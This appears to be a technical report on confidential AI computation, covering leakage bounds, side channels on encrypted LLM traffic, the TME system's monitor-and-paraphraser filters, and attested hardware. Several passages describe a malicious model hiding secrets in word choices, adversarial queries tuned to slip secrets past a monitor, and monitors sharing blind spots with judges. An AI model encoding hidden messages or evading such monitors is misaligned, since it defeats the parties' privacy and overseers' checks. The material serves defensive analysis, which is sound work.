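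Everything else the parties can observe also counts toward the ceiling. If the environment sometimes returns an error instead of a yes or no, it has three possible outputs and can reveal up to 1.6 bits. The absence of a message can reveal information too. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, a model looks through a day's camera recordings of rented business premises and alerts the landlord and tenant only if it finds severe damage. If no alert comes, the landlord learns that the model found none, so a year of daily checks gives the landlord up to 365 bits.

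### Asking the same question again

One comparison reveals little about Bob's fortune, but Alice can lie about her own and ask again. If she submits the middle of the remaining range each time, every answer halves that range, so 32 answers are enough to find the exact value of a 32-bit figure.

This attack works equally well against MPC, and even against an ideal third party, because neither can stop Alice from lying about her own fortune. The figure leaks because the parties agreed to 32 runs, so a better model or stronger cryptography wouldn't help.

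Limiting the number of runs does help. With five answers, Alice can halve the range five times, which leaves about 134 million possibilities. The limit has to apply to Bob's data rather than to Alice's account, or she could ask friends to submit further guesses. The environment could also keep a fingerprint of Alice's first input and refuse any other, but she would then need Bob's consent to submit a corrected figure.

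Another remedy is to add noise. Suppose the environment reverses its verdict at random one time in four. Each answer then carries at most 1 − H(¼) ≈ 0.19 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that the noise adds. Alice would therefore need at least about 170 answers instead of 32. But honest users would get a wrong verdict a quarter of the time, and Alice would still succeed if she could keep asking. Noise works better for numerical answers, such as an average salary, where a small error does little harm.

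### Why free text is hard to police

Alice and Bob might want a paragraph of reasons along with the verdict. The answer could then reveal thousands of bits about their inputs, so their privacy would depend on what the model writes.

Suppose Bob's plan states that a single customer, a local steelworks, provides 70 percent of his sales. A filter can delete the customer's name and the figure from the paragraph. But the model could still paraphrase the secret by writing that one industrial buyer accounts for most of the revenue. It could also imply the secret without mentioning sales, by writing that the business wouldn't survive the closure of the town's largest employer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* calls such leaks semantic, as opposed to verbatim, and describes a separate monitor for them.

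A malicious model could also hide information in its choice of words. Each choice between "risky" and "hazardous" can encode one bit, so 32 such choices could encode Bob's bank balance in a paragraph that doesn't mention money. A filter that checks only the paragraph's meaning would miss this. Having a second model reword the paragraph would scramble most codes of this kind, but it would preserve anything the paragraph implies.

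More fundamentally, F no longer defines what the answer may reveal. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that the same detail may be fine to tell a close friend, risky to tell a manager and unnecessary when asking about housing, and that people often disagree about what violates their privacy. Fixed filtering rules can't settle such cases.

Scoring each plan in a separate run, as a defence against prompt injection, would also avoid much of this problem. Each party would receive an explanation of only its own score, though the reasons for the other's score may be what it most wanted to know.

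### Whether models disclose only what the context warrants

If the parties allow free text, they need a model that can judge what to leave out. Researchers usually test this judgment against contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it was shared fit the norms of the context. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

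GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39 percent of the time on an early benchmark called ConfAIde, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). Newer models still have this problem. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a later benchmark of agents that answer from company documents, where neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved it.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. The agents read private chats, calendars and notes, then write a message or schedule an event for the user. The benchmark checks whether the message or event contains only information that suits the task and the recipient. A program generates scenarios likely to cause leaks, without using any of the models under test. Leakage rates differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that completed the tasks about equally well. Because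 the scenarios are deliberately difficult, these rates can be used to rank agents but don't predict how often they leak in ordinary use. Alice and Bob should test a model for leaks separately from accuracy, since an accurate model may still leak private information.

In a conversation, the other side can keep asking questions. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had two language models exchange messages, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holder gave the information to rightful recipients who needed it, but also to others who had no right to it. *Loyal Agents* adds that contextual norms don't cover a recipient who deliberately probes for facts to use against the other side. A rival like Bob would do that, so the published rates may be too favorable for a model that negotiates or answers follow-up questions.

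In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), training a model on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on the PrivacyLens benchmark without making the model less useful. *Privacy Conductor* argues that a trained model still decides what to disclose. It contrasts such training with AirGapAgent, which gives an agent only the data its task requires, so the agent can't disclose anything else. Alice and Bob can follow the same principle by removing names, addresses and customer lists before they submit their plans. They can't remove the forecasts and debts that the model has to compare, so a one-word answer remains the safer way to protect those.

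### What encrypted traffic reveals

The leaks discussed so far have all been in the answer itself. Shumailov and colleagues expect that attackers will also be able to exploit side channels in a TCME. Some of these, such as power use, depend on the processor, while others are visible to anyone who can watch the network connection.

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. Under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, an encrypted message is typically longer than the original by a fixed number of bytes. Since "first" has five letters and "second" has six, an eavesdropper could infer the verdict from a one-byte difference in length. In the landlord example, the system sends a message only when it finds damage, so an eavesdropper could infer the result from whether a message is sent at all.

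The time a model takes can also reveal its answer. A model writes one token at a time, so longer replies take longer, and *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this to estimate a reply's length. When a model classified texts as positive or negative and explained its choice, the length of the explanation tended to differ by class, so an observer could use the time to help guess the class. A judge that reasons privately before it returns one word has the same weakness. Encryption doesn't hide this timing from Bob, because he is entitled to receive the verdict and can see when it arrives.

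Most research on these leaks concerns chatbots, which stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. In 2024, many services sent one token per packet, so the packet sizes revealed the length of every token. Lengths alone leave many possibilities, since a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun has nearly 800,000 possible completions. But in *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to guess the likely ones. The model accurately reconstructed 27 percent of an assistant's responses and identified the topic of 53 percent.

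Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes the company's fix, which adds a random amount of filler to each streamed message. Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples, but found that the attack's accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. They also noted that the attacker can't check whether a reconstruction is right.

### Whisper Leak and later findings

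Identifying a topic is easier than reconstructing a reply. McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about it, many times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. For each model, they trained a classifier and tested it on versions of the question it hadn't seen. Their score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing scores about 50. The best classifiers scored above 97 percent for 17 models, between 82 and 84 percent for Google's Gemini models, and 71 and 78 percent for two Amazon models.

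McDonald and Bar Or also projected these results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For the same 17 models, a classifier would find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because, as other figures in the same table imply, each test included only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among them would have cut the projected share of alarms that were correct from 100 percent to less than 5 percent. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same work, acknowledges that the amount and variety of the test data limit these projections.

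The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't respond. All the scores above predate the fixes. McDonald and Bar Or also measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, where defences worked unusually badly.

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
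| Adding random filler to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its Azure service, which now adds random filler. A score of 92.9 percent is consistent with this, because the tests contained almost as many target conversations as unrelated ones. The same classifier could produce far too many false alarms when only one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or concede that better classifiers may change that. OpenAI also adds filler by default, but customers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network, according to its developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

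A provider's fix may not protect people who use its model through another company's application. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic host themselves. In several others, the provider pads or groups the tokens, but the application then forwards them to the user one at a time.

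Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70 percent of the content of medical and legal conversations, measured by similarity to the originals. Their attacker could use the same application and had collected thousands of sample conversations on the same subjects. The medical questions followed a standard form, so the best-matching sample was almost as similar to the hidden question as the final reconstruction was. The result is therefore more worrying for services that use standard forms than for free conversation.

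Their results also show why filler can work for one model and fail for another. In a simulation, filler left the observer with little more than the number of tokens that arrived together. That number was useless for GPT-4o, where the observer picked the right topic out of ten 10 or 11 percent of the time, but for DeepSeek's model it was enough to identify the topic of 73 percent of medical and 54 percent of legal conversations.

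The difference probably comes from how DeepSeek's model produces text. To save time, some systems guess several tokens ahead and keep the correct guesses. Predictable text yields longer runs of correct guesses, so the timing of the reply depends on its content. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an attack that used such patterns to identify users' queries with over 90 percent accuracy. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) proposes defences that can completely prevent the attacks it describes. Alice and Bob could turn this guessing off, since they need only one verdict and can wait for it.

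In the largest recent test, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten small open models. A classifier that used only the encrypted traffic identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and which of six types of request was made with 76.7 percent accuracy. The conditions favored the observer, who had access to labeled examples of every model and type of request. The exchanges also used only 60 different prompts and ran on the researchers' own server.

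The same team recorded traffic from groups of agents working together and identified which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. Traffic from a single agent was enough to detect the task. If two companies' negotiating agents run on separate machines, an outsider might therefore learn that the companies are discussing a contract, even if every word stays secret. Running both agents inside one enclave would keep their messages off the network.

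### Fixed length and fixed timing

The surest way to hide an answer's length is to make every answer the same length. The environment pads each answer to an agreed maximum length before encryption, and the recipient's software removes the padding. Alice and Bob need only one byte of padding, which brings "first" to six characters.

Filler of random length is weaker protection. Suppose the environment adds between 0 and 15 characters, with each number equally likely. "First" then takes up 5 to 20 characters and "second" 6 to 21. A 5-character message must be "first" and a 21-character message must be "second", so on average one run in 16 reveals the verdict. The other 15 reveal nothing, but an observer who sees the same comparison repeated will eventually see a run that reveals the verdict.

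*Where the Savings Go* notes that random delays reduce what timing reveals but don't eliminate it, and that random padding averages out over repeated requests. If the delays are independent, averaging the times of 100 replies makes the noise ten times smaller. A limit on runs therefore reduces what the timing reveals as well as what the answers reveal.

To hide the timing completely, the environment has to release every verdict at a fixed time after the run begins, late enough for the slowest case to finish. If the judge may write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second, the deadline has to be at least 40 seconds plus the time needed to read the plans, even if most runs finish in ten seconds. The environment also has to cut the reasoning off at 2,000 tokens, because a late verdict would reveal that the case was difficult.

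An earlier deadline saves time but leaves some cases exposed. *Mirage* (2026), a defence for shared caches, delays replies until the time by which about 97 percent of uncached requests would be ready, so the slowest 3 percent still stand out. Versions with shorter delays that imitated the natural spread left differences that an attacker could exploit. Delaying only the first token of a streamed reply is also unsafe because the model keeps generating tokens in the meantime, so *Mirage* delays the whole stream.

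If a public chatbot padded every reply to 1,000 tokens, a 50-token reply would use 20 times as much data, and users would lose the streaming that makes the chatbot feel responsive. Alice and Bob need only a one-word answer, so they can turn streaming off and receive one message of fixed size at a fixed time. The environment should send the same size of message at the same time when a run fails or there is nothing to report.

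## One built system measured against the standard

A one-word answer protects Alice and Bob well, but some questions need a sentence or a list. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) describes a system that allows such answers. The trusted model environment (TME) runs a model inside protected hardware, lets it write free text about private data, and relies on filters to catch secrets in that text. Unlike a TCME, the TME exists as working software, so Duddu and He could measure how often it leaks, how accurate it is and how long it takes.

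### Three tasks

TME handles three kinds of question, and Duddu and He tested each on a public data set that stood in for private data.

- **Questions about a private document.** One party supplies a document, and the others each submit a question and receive an answer. The test used 250 passages and 1,250 questions from SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension benchmark.
- **The overlap of private sets.** Each party submits several short texts, and everyone learns which categories appear in every party's set. If Alice's texts describe a film and a company, and Bob's describe a different company and an athlete, the answer is "companies". The test used 250 Wikipedia abstracts from DBpedia14, which sorts them into 14 classes.
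- **Retrieval from a private database.** The parties query a database without seeing its records. The test used 1,000 passages and 250 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers often depend on more than one passage.

Duddu and He used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B. These are small by current standards because the model and its filters had to fit on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which ran in confidential-computing mode beside a protected Intel processor. They expect that a new system prompt would adapt TME to other uses, including those that Shumailov and colleagues proposed, such as checking whether research groups are competing.

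### The path of one query

Suppose Alice supplies her business plan with a list of the details that must stay secret, and Bob submits a question about it. Before either of them arrives, the operator has hardened the model with latent adversarial training. This works on the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. The training software shifts these numbers in whatever direction makes the model most likely to reveal a secret, then adjusts the model to withhold it anyway. Slightly simplified, the training minimizes

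E[ max −log(1 − P(secret | h + δ)) ] + β · KL,

where h stands for the internal numbers, δ is the worst shift within a fixed distance, and P is the probability that the answer reveals a secret. The first term is close to zero when P is small and grows without limit as P approaches 1. KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets how heavily such movement counts. The training changes only a small add-on, about 2 percent of the model's size.

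Bob's question then goes through four steps.

1. The hardened model writes an answer and pads it to a fixed number of tokens, so that the writing time doesn't reveal the answer's length.
2. A second model, the monitor, checks whether the answer reveals anything on Alice's list, either word for word or indirectly. If it finds nothing, the answer goes out unchanged.
3. If the monitor finds a leak, or gives a verdict that the software can't read, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without the secret. The monitor and the paraphraser are both Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with different instructions.
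4. The enclave signs a record of the run.

The record contains hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the model's weights, the inputs, the system prompt, the answer, the monitor's verdict and any rewrite. Each signature covers the previous ones, so nobody can swap the model or the input afterwards without invalidating the rest. Whoever checks the record supplies a random number, which prevents the host from presenting an old record. When many parties use the system at once, the enclave combines their hashes in a tree and signs only the top hash. Each party can check its own entry using a few neighboring hashes, without seeing anyone else's data.

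Two details fall short of the ideal. Duddu and He write that the hash of a private input reveals nothing about it, but for a short number this is true only if the enclave hashes it together with a secret random value. The padding covers only the first step. An answer that needs no rewriting takes about 11 seconds and a rewritten one about 40, so Bob could tell from the delay that his question had involved something secret. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would prevent this.

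### How much it leaked

Duddu and He tested TME with ordinary questions and two kinds of hostile queries, adversarial and indirect. Programs that already knew the secrets generated the adversarial queries and tuned them to extract those secrets. Such queries are harder to withstand than those from an attacker who must first find out what is hidden. The indirect queries tried to make the model describe a secret or spell it out. For document questions, the table shows how often the answer contained a secret verbatim.

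| Model | Query | Undefended | Hardened | Hardened and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Adversarial | 100% | 18% | 1% |
| gemma-2-9b | Adversarial | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Adversarial | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| Ministral-8B | Indirect | 54% | 18% | 1% |
| gemma-2-9b | Indirect | 22% | 33% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Indirect | 63% | 14% | 1% |

If paraphrases and hints also count as leaks, the full system leaked in 1 to 3 percent of answers to adversarial queries and 2 to 5 percent of answers to indirect ones. The rates for the other two tasks were similar, at 2 to 4 percent for set overlap and 0 to 5 percent for the database.

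Hardening alone isn't enough, and it sometimes increases leakage. It raised gemma-2-9b's leakage under indirect queries from 22 to 33 percent for documents, and from 61 to 89 percent for the database. Duddu and He attribute these increases to an unintended interaction between resistance to adversarial queries and leakage under indirect ones. Hardening also made all three models leak more when answering ordinary questions about documents. Ministral-8B's rate, for example, rose from 1 to 9 percent. The filters then removed most of the leaks. In a separate test, the monitor caught 93 percent of OLMo-2-7B's leaks about documents. If the hardened model leaks in 16 percent of its answers and the monitor misses 7 percent of those leaks, about 1.1 percent of answers still leak, which matches the table. The monitor did worst on the same model's set overlaps, where it missed a quarter of the leaks.

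### Accuracy and delay

Duddu and He scored each answer to a document question by how closely its words matched those of the correct answer, using a measure (F1) that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no words in common. The full system scored 0.62, 0.80 and 0.71 with the three models, compared with 0.64, 0.81 and 0.73 without the defences. Scores for database answers fell by 0.02 to 0.03. The defences also lowered the models' scores on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

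The scores for set overlap are more troubling. Gemma-2-9b fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and the other two models stayed near 0.68. If the true overlap has three categories and a model lists three but gets only two right, it scores 0.67. An ideal third party would never make that mistake, which can also harm privacy. The wrong category may be one that only Alice's set contains, and Bob would then learn something about her set that the true answer would have hidden. The leak rates exclude these errors because they cover only names, places, dates and contact details in the texts. Most of the errors come from the models themselves, so better filters wouldn't prevent them, though larger models would probably make fewer.

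The hostile queries also do not test whether one party can change the answer that the others receive. This matters for set overlap, where all parties receive the same answer and any of them could plant an instruction in its texts, but it hardly matters for document questions, where each party gets its own answer.

The delays are easier to accept. The model takes 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a document question, the monitor adds 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite adds another 29.4. Even with a rewrite, an answer takes less time than most of the cryptographic methods take to produce a single token. Hashing a model's weights takes about a minute but is done only once, and signing each record adds less than 0.2 percent.

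### Reading the whole database

The database task also leaks information before the model writes anything. An ordinary retrieval system finds the few records most similar to the question and reads only those. A host that can see which records the enclave opens can infer what the question was about, even if it can't read them. In the tests, an observer who picked one of the opened records at random had a 63 percent chance of picking one relevant to the question.

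TME therefore reads every record in the same order for every question. The model writes a short note on each record and composes its answer from the notes. The observer's chance of success fell to 5 percent, which Duddu and He equate with random guessing. The length of the notes may still reveal which records are relevant. Duddu and He suggest padding the notes but leave that for future work.

Scanning every record added an overhead of 233 percent over ordinary retrieval for a database of 10 records and 2,567 percent for one of 80. At two to three seconds per record, 1,000 records would take between half an hour and an hour, and 100,000 would take two to four days. Several parties can share one scan, but Duddu and He still consider databases of more than 100,000 records impractical.

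### Three percent and negligible

Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible. That is fair in everyday language for a system that cuts leaks from 100 percent to 1 percent, but cryptographers use the word for something far smaller. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) gives 40 or 80 as typical values for the statistical security parameter, which covers attacks that get a single chance to succeed. A value of 40 allows a failure probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, plus a negligible term for attacks that depend on computing power. If every query carries the same independent risk, the difference in the total chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of queries.

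| Chance of a leak per query | Chance of at least one leak in 100 queries |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 95% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | About 1 in 11 billion |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that many queries have a small chance of producing a given bad output, and that much of the risk in actual use comes from the few with the highest chance. A system that leaks 3 percent of the time on average could therefore leak half the time on one type of question, and a malicious party would keep asking that type. However, a leak in these tests may be a single name or date rather than a whole document, and the 3 percent applies to hostile queries. With ordinary questions about documents, the full system leaked at most 2 percent of the time.

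The tests are also too small to establish a much lower leak rate. Each task had a test set of about 100 records or queries, and although Duddu and He ran every test five times, the variation between runs was often as large as the leak rate. Even zero leaks in 100 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

A leak rate of a few percent may be about what such filters can achieve at present. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tested a different system, which tracks where an agent's information may go and also checks the content. The system's leak rates ranged from 0 to 3.3 percent across several sets of attacks, some designed to confuse a model about what is sensitive. The two systems were tested on different benchmarks, so these results don't show which is better.

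### Secrets that nobody listed

All of TME's leak rates depend on a list of secrets. The data sets came without one, so Duddu and He used Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to find people, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If Presidio missed a name, the model wasn't trained to withhold it, the monitor didn't check for it, and any leak of it wasn't counted. Duddu and He acknowledge that their rates are lower bounds, and that people would have to label the secrets to measure how far the true rates exceed them.

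The gap could be substantial. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) found that Presidio detected 89 percent of personal details in tidy text and 78 percent in messy text. For locations, it detected 73 and 46 percent. The test text contained invented town names, which may be harder to recognize than the real ones in Wikipedia. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on 25 languages and a much wider range of details. Presidio found only 7 percent of the most sensitive ones, which include medical and criminal records. That figure is weak evidence of how well Presidio handles English passages and five simple categories, but it would matter to a hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 percent of the same items, so a language model could draw up a better list.

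In real use, Alice would write the list herself. She would remember to include her customers' names but might not think to add that one customer provides 70 percent of her sales. Evans and colleagues describe the same difficulty in defining security by a "laundry list" of violations, because nobody can tell when the list is complete. Unlike an ideal third party, which needs no list, TME permits every disclosure that Alice's list omits.

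The tests also left out the hardest cases, because Duddu and He removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a listed secret. The system therefore never had to choose between answering and protecting a secret. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but rivals are likely to ask such questions. If Bob asks whether Alice's business could survive losing a customer, any honest answer reveals something about how much it depends on a single customer. Only the parties can decide whether to allow that, and they have to do so when they define F.

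### One model as monitor and judge

A text search can count word-for-word leaks. To count paraphrases and hints, Duddu and He used a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to judge whether each answer revealed a secret. The monitor is also Qwen3-8B, so if that model can't detect some kind of hint, the monitor will let it through and the judge will probably miss it too.

Duddu and He chose Qwen3-8B because it comes from a different developer than the three models it supervises, which they expected to prevent bias. That is a reason to trust the monitor's view of the other models' answers, but it doesn't make the judge independent of the monitor. Using a third developer's model as the judge might help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges from different providers share almost as many errors as judges from one provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*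 (2025) recommends checking each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. For TME, that would mean having people read a sample of the released answers. Until then, the word-for-word rates are the firmer evidence.

Shared errors also limit how much additional monitors could improve the system. If each extra monitor caught 90 percent of the leaks that earlier ones missed, 11 would bring a 3 percent leak rate below 2⁻⁴⁰. But a leak that gets past the first few monitors is likely to be one that most models overlook, so later monitors would catch a much smaller share.

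### Attackers who plan for the monitor

In an appendix, Duddu and He test a stronger attacker, who tunes queries both to extract a secret and to get it past the monitor. Against models without hardening, the attack worked on 3 to 18 percent of document questions and about 60 percent of database queries. They conclude that such attacks are not effective against the hardened models.

Their results support this for eight of the nine combinations of task and model, where at most 5 percent of attacks succeeded. The exception is gemma-2-9b answering database queries, which hardening had already made worse under indirect queries. There, the secret got past the monitor in 30 percent of attacks, so an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The reported rates are all close to multiples of one fortieth, which suggests about 40 attempts per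 combination. With that few attempts, the true success rate could be about 7 percent even if none succeeded.

Alice and Bob could avoid that combination by testing their chosen model and task in the same way. They could also keep TME's enclave and signed records but allow only a fixed set of short answers, as in a TCME. That would replace a measured leak rate with a firm limit on how much information each answer can reveal.

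Neither the filters nor a fixed set of answers can stop secrets from leaking through the hardware. Duddu and He exclude side channels in the enclave from their evaluation and assume that the operator has installed the existing defences against them. They argue that side channels are a separate problem and that better hardware protections could be added to TME directly.

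## Running the model in attested hardware

The filters in a system like TME are of little use if the machine's owner can read its memory. Bob could bypass them by paying the owner for a copy of Alice's plan. A TEE should prevent the owner from reading the memory, and Alice and Bob need attestation to confirm remotely that they are using one.

Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the confidential virtual machine, the kind of TEE that AI services now use, which can hold a complete operating system and ordinary programs. On a normal cloud server, the host's control software can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, with a key that no software can read. The host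 still manages the memory but can read only encrypted data, although it can detect which parts of the memory the program uses.

### One session, from start-up to answer

Suppose Alice and Bob rent such a machine to compare their business plans. It starts in stages: firmware, a loader, the core of the operating system (the kernel), and finally the program that runs the model. Before each stage runs, the machine adds the hash of that stage to a protected register:

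R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(stage)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If the host swaps the kernel, the final value changes, and no later stage can change it back. This value, the measurement, identifies what the machine loaded.

Alice then sends a random number, called a nonce. In the notation of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the hardware replies with

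σ = Sign_sk(Hash(Code), nonce),

where sk is a secret key inside the chip. As in TME's signed records, the nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report. Bob sends a nonce of his own and gets his own report. Both reports should also contain a public key that the environment created at start-up. If Alice and Bob compare these keys, they can be sure that they have reached the same environment. Otherwise, the host could run two identical copies and pair Alice's plan with one that Bob never submitted.

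Alice's software checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. Without this chain, she would know only that some key had signed the hash. Her software also checks the firmware version, because she can't rely on a report from a version with a known flaw.

Next, Alice compares the measurement with the published code. This requires somebody to build the program from that code and get exactly the same hash, which is often impossible because small details, such as the time of the build, end up in the program. A common substitute is to have a service such as GitHub Actions build the program and certify the result, but then Alice has to trust that service too.

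A match shows only which code is running. If the published program sends a copy of every plan to the host, an uncompromised machine will run that program and sign a valid report, so someone Alice trusts must read the code.

If the model is proprietary, its developer can upload the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to a machine with an acceptable report. Alice and Bob could protect their plans the same way, so that neither plan becomes readable until the environment has passed both parties' checks. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which the right program started with the wrong settings gets the encrypted weights but no key. The report covered a whole machine, so two different programs on it had the same report, and either could have fetched the other's secrets. The company's engineers therefore had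 to give each program its own identity.

Alice now encrypts her plan with the environment's public key and sends it. The host can see the message's size and arrival time. Inside the environment, the plan is plain text, and a flaw in any program there could expose it.

Finally, the environment encrypts the verdict with keys that Alice and Bob supplied. These keys also need protection. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports a flaw in Venice, a service that passes encrypted prompts to protected machines run by other companies. The key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers, even though the prompts arrived encrypted at a genuine TEE.

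### An ideal version of the hardware

*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) models the protected processor as an ideal functionality. In the model, the processor's owner can install a program and run it on an input. The processor keeps the program's memory private between runs and signs every output together with the identity of the enclave and the program that produced it. Anyone can check the signature. The owner can refuse to run the program again but can't read its memory or forge an output.

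Pass and colleagues proved that this isn't quite enough for Alice and Bob to replace Yao's friend under a strict standard of security that covers protocols running side by side. Two parties can meet that standard for any ordinary function if both have a protected processor, but not if only one does. Part of the difficulty is that a signed output is lasting evidence that the computation took place, whereas the ideal third party leaves nothing that Bob could show to outsiders. With a small additional setup assumption, people with ordinary computers can safely share a server's protected processor, as Alice and Bob would.

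Early stopping, which Cleve proved two parties can't avoid on their own, remains a problem. Pass and colleagues found that protected processors can't prevent it in general unless they have trusted clocks. Even with trusted clocks, both parties need such a processor, so a single machine at Bob's company would not be enough.

The model assumes that the signature covers the whole program and each output, but an attestation report from commercial hardware usually covers only what the machine loaded at launch. The measured program therefore has to sign its own outputs, as TME does. The report also doesn't cover anything left out of the measurement.

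### What the measurement can miss

Incomplete measurement was a major theme when the security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. As Gloria Z explains, a program's behavior can depend on feature flags, environment variables and its startup arguments. If the measurement omits any of these, the host can change what the program does without changing its hash.

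For example, Alice and Bob's software might have a debugging option that writes every prompt to a log. The code is the same whether the option is on or off, so the report will be the same unless the measurement includes the option. An auditor who reads the code carefully without checking how the host starts it could miss this.

Tinfoil, a small provider of private inference, addresses the problem by including a fingerprint of its configuration file in the measured start-up command. The first program to run enforces the settings in that file, collects reports from attached devices, and adds the results to the signed report.

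A poorly designed fingerprint of the weights can cause a similar problem. If it doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, or if the software computes it before compressing the weights, two models that behave differently could have the same fingerprint. Alice and Bob would then have a valid report for a model they hadn't agreed on.

A measurement taken at launch can also become outdated. Anyone who takes control of the kernel afterwards can replace programs or change settings without affecting the measurement. Designers therefore remove whatever the model doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

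### Extending the protection to graphics processors

A language model runs mostly on graphics processors, whose memory is outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia's H100, the chip that TME used, has a confidential mode with its own secret key and signed report. The virtual machine should fetch this report at start-up and send it to Alice with its own. The two processors can then encrypt the traffic between them. Alice has to check both reports, because a genuine confidential virtual machine could otherwise send her plan to a graphics processor with its protection switched off.

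The largest models don't fit on one graphics processor. If a model needs eight, Alice has to check eight reports in addition to the main processor's. The graphics processors also exchange intermediate results, from which an eavesdropper might reconstruct part of her plan. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can encrypt their connection to the main processor, but not the fast direct links between graphics processors. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt those links too.

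Shumailov and colleagues found that the H100 and H200 don't guarantee statelessness, and encrypting the links doesn't provide that guarantee. Alice and Bob should therefore insist on a reset between runs on newer chips too, or on a report that covers the erasure.

### Who holds the signing keys

All these reports depend on a few manufacturers, mainly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which create the chips' secret keys and certify them. Anyone who obtains such a key, or who can certify a new one, could sign a report for any software without having the chip, and Alice could not tell it from a real one.

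*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* assumes that all parties trust the hardware manufacturer. This is reasonable for two bakeries comparing business plans, but less so if one party plans to compete with the manufacturer (e.g. Nvidia).

Using hardware from two manufacturers would protect the verdict better than the secrets. Suppose Alice and Bob send their plans to one Intel machine and one AMD machine, and accept a verdict only if both return it. An attacker would have to forge reports from both manufacturers to control the verdict. But each machine receives both plans, so one forged report would be enough to steal them. Splitting the plans so that neither machine could read them would require running the model under MPC, which is far too slow for whole documents.

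Gloria Z considers hardware the hardest part of the system to audit, because outsiders can't inspect how manufacturers design and make their chips. Open designs for security chips exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some are in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But an open design doesn't show that a particular chip follows it. Another approach derives a chip's key from tiny, random manufacturing differences, so the manufacturer doesn't have to create and install the key.

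### Services in use and on paper

Several companies already sell or offer AI that runs in attested hardware.

| Service or design | Status | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | The design and the software images for its servers |
| Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp | In use | The design and Trail of Bits' findings |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use | The design |
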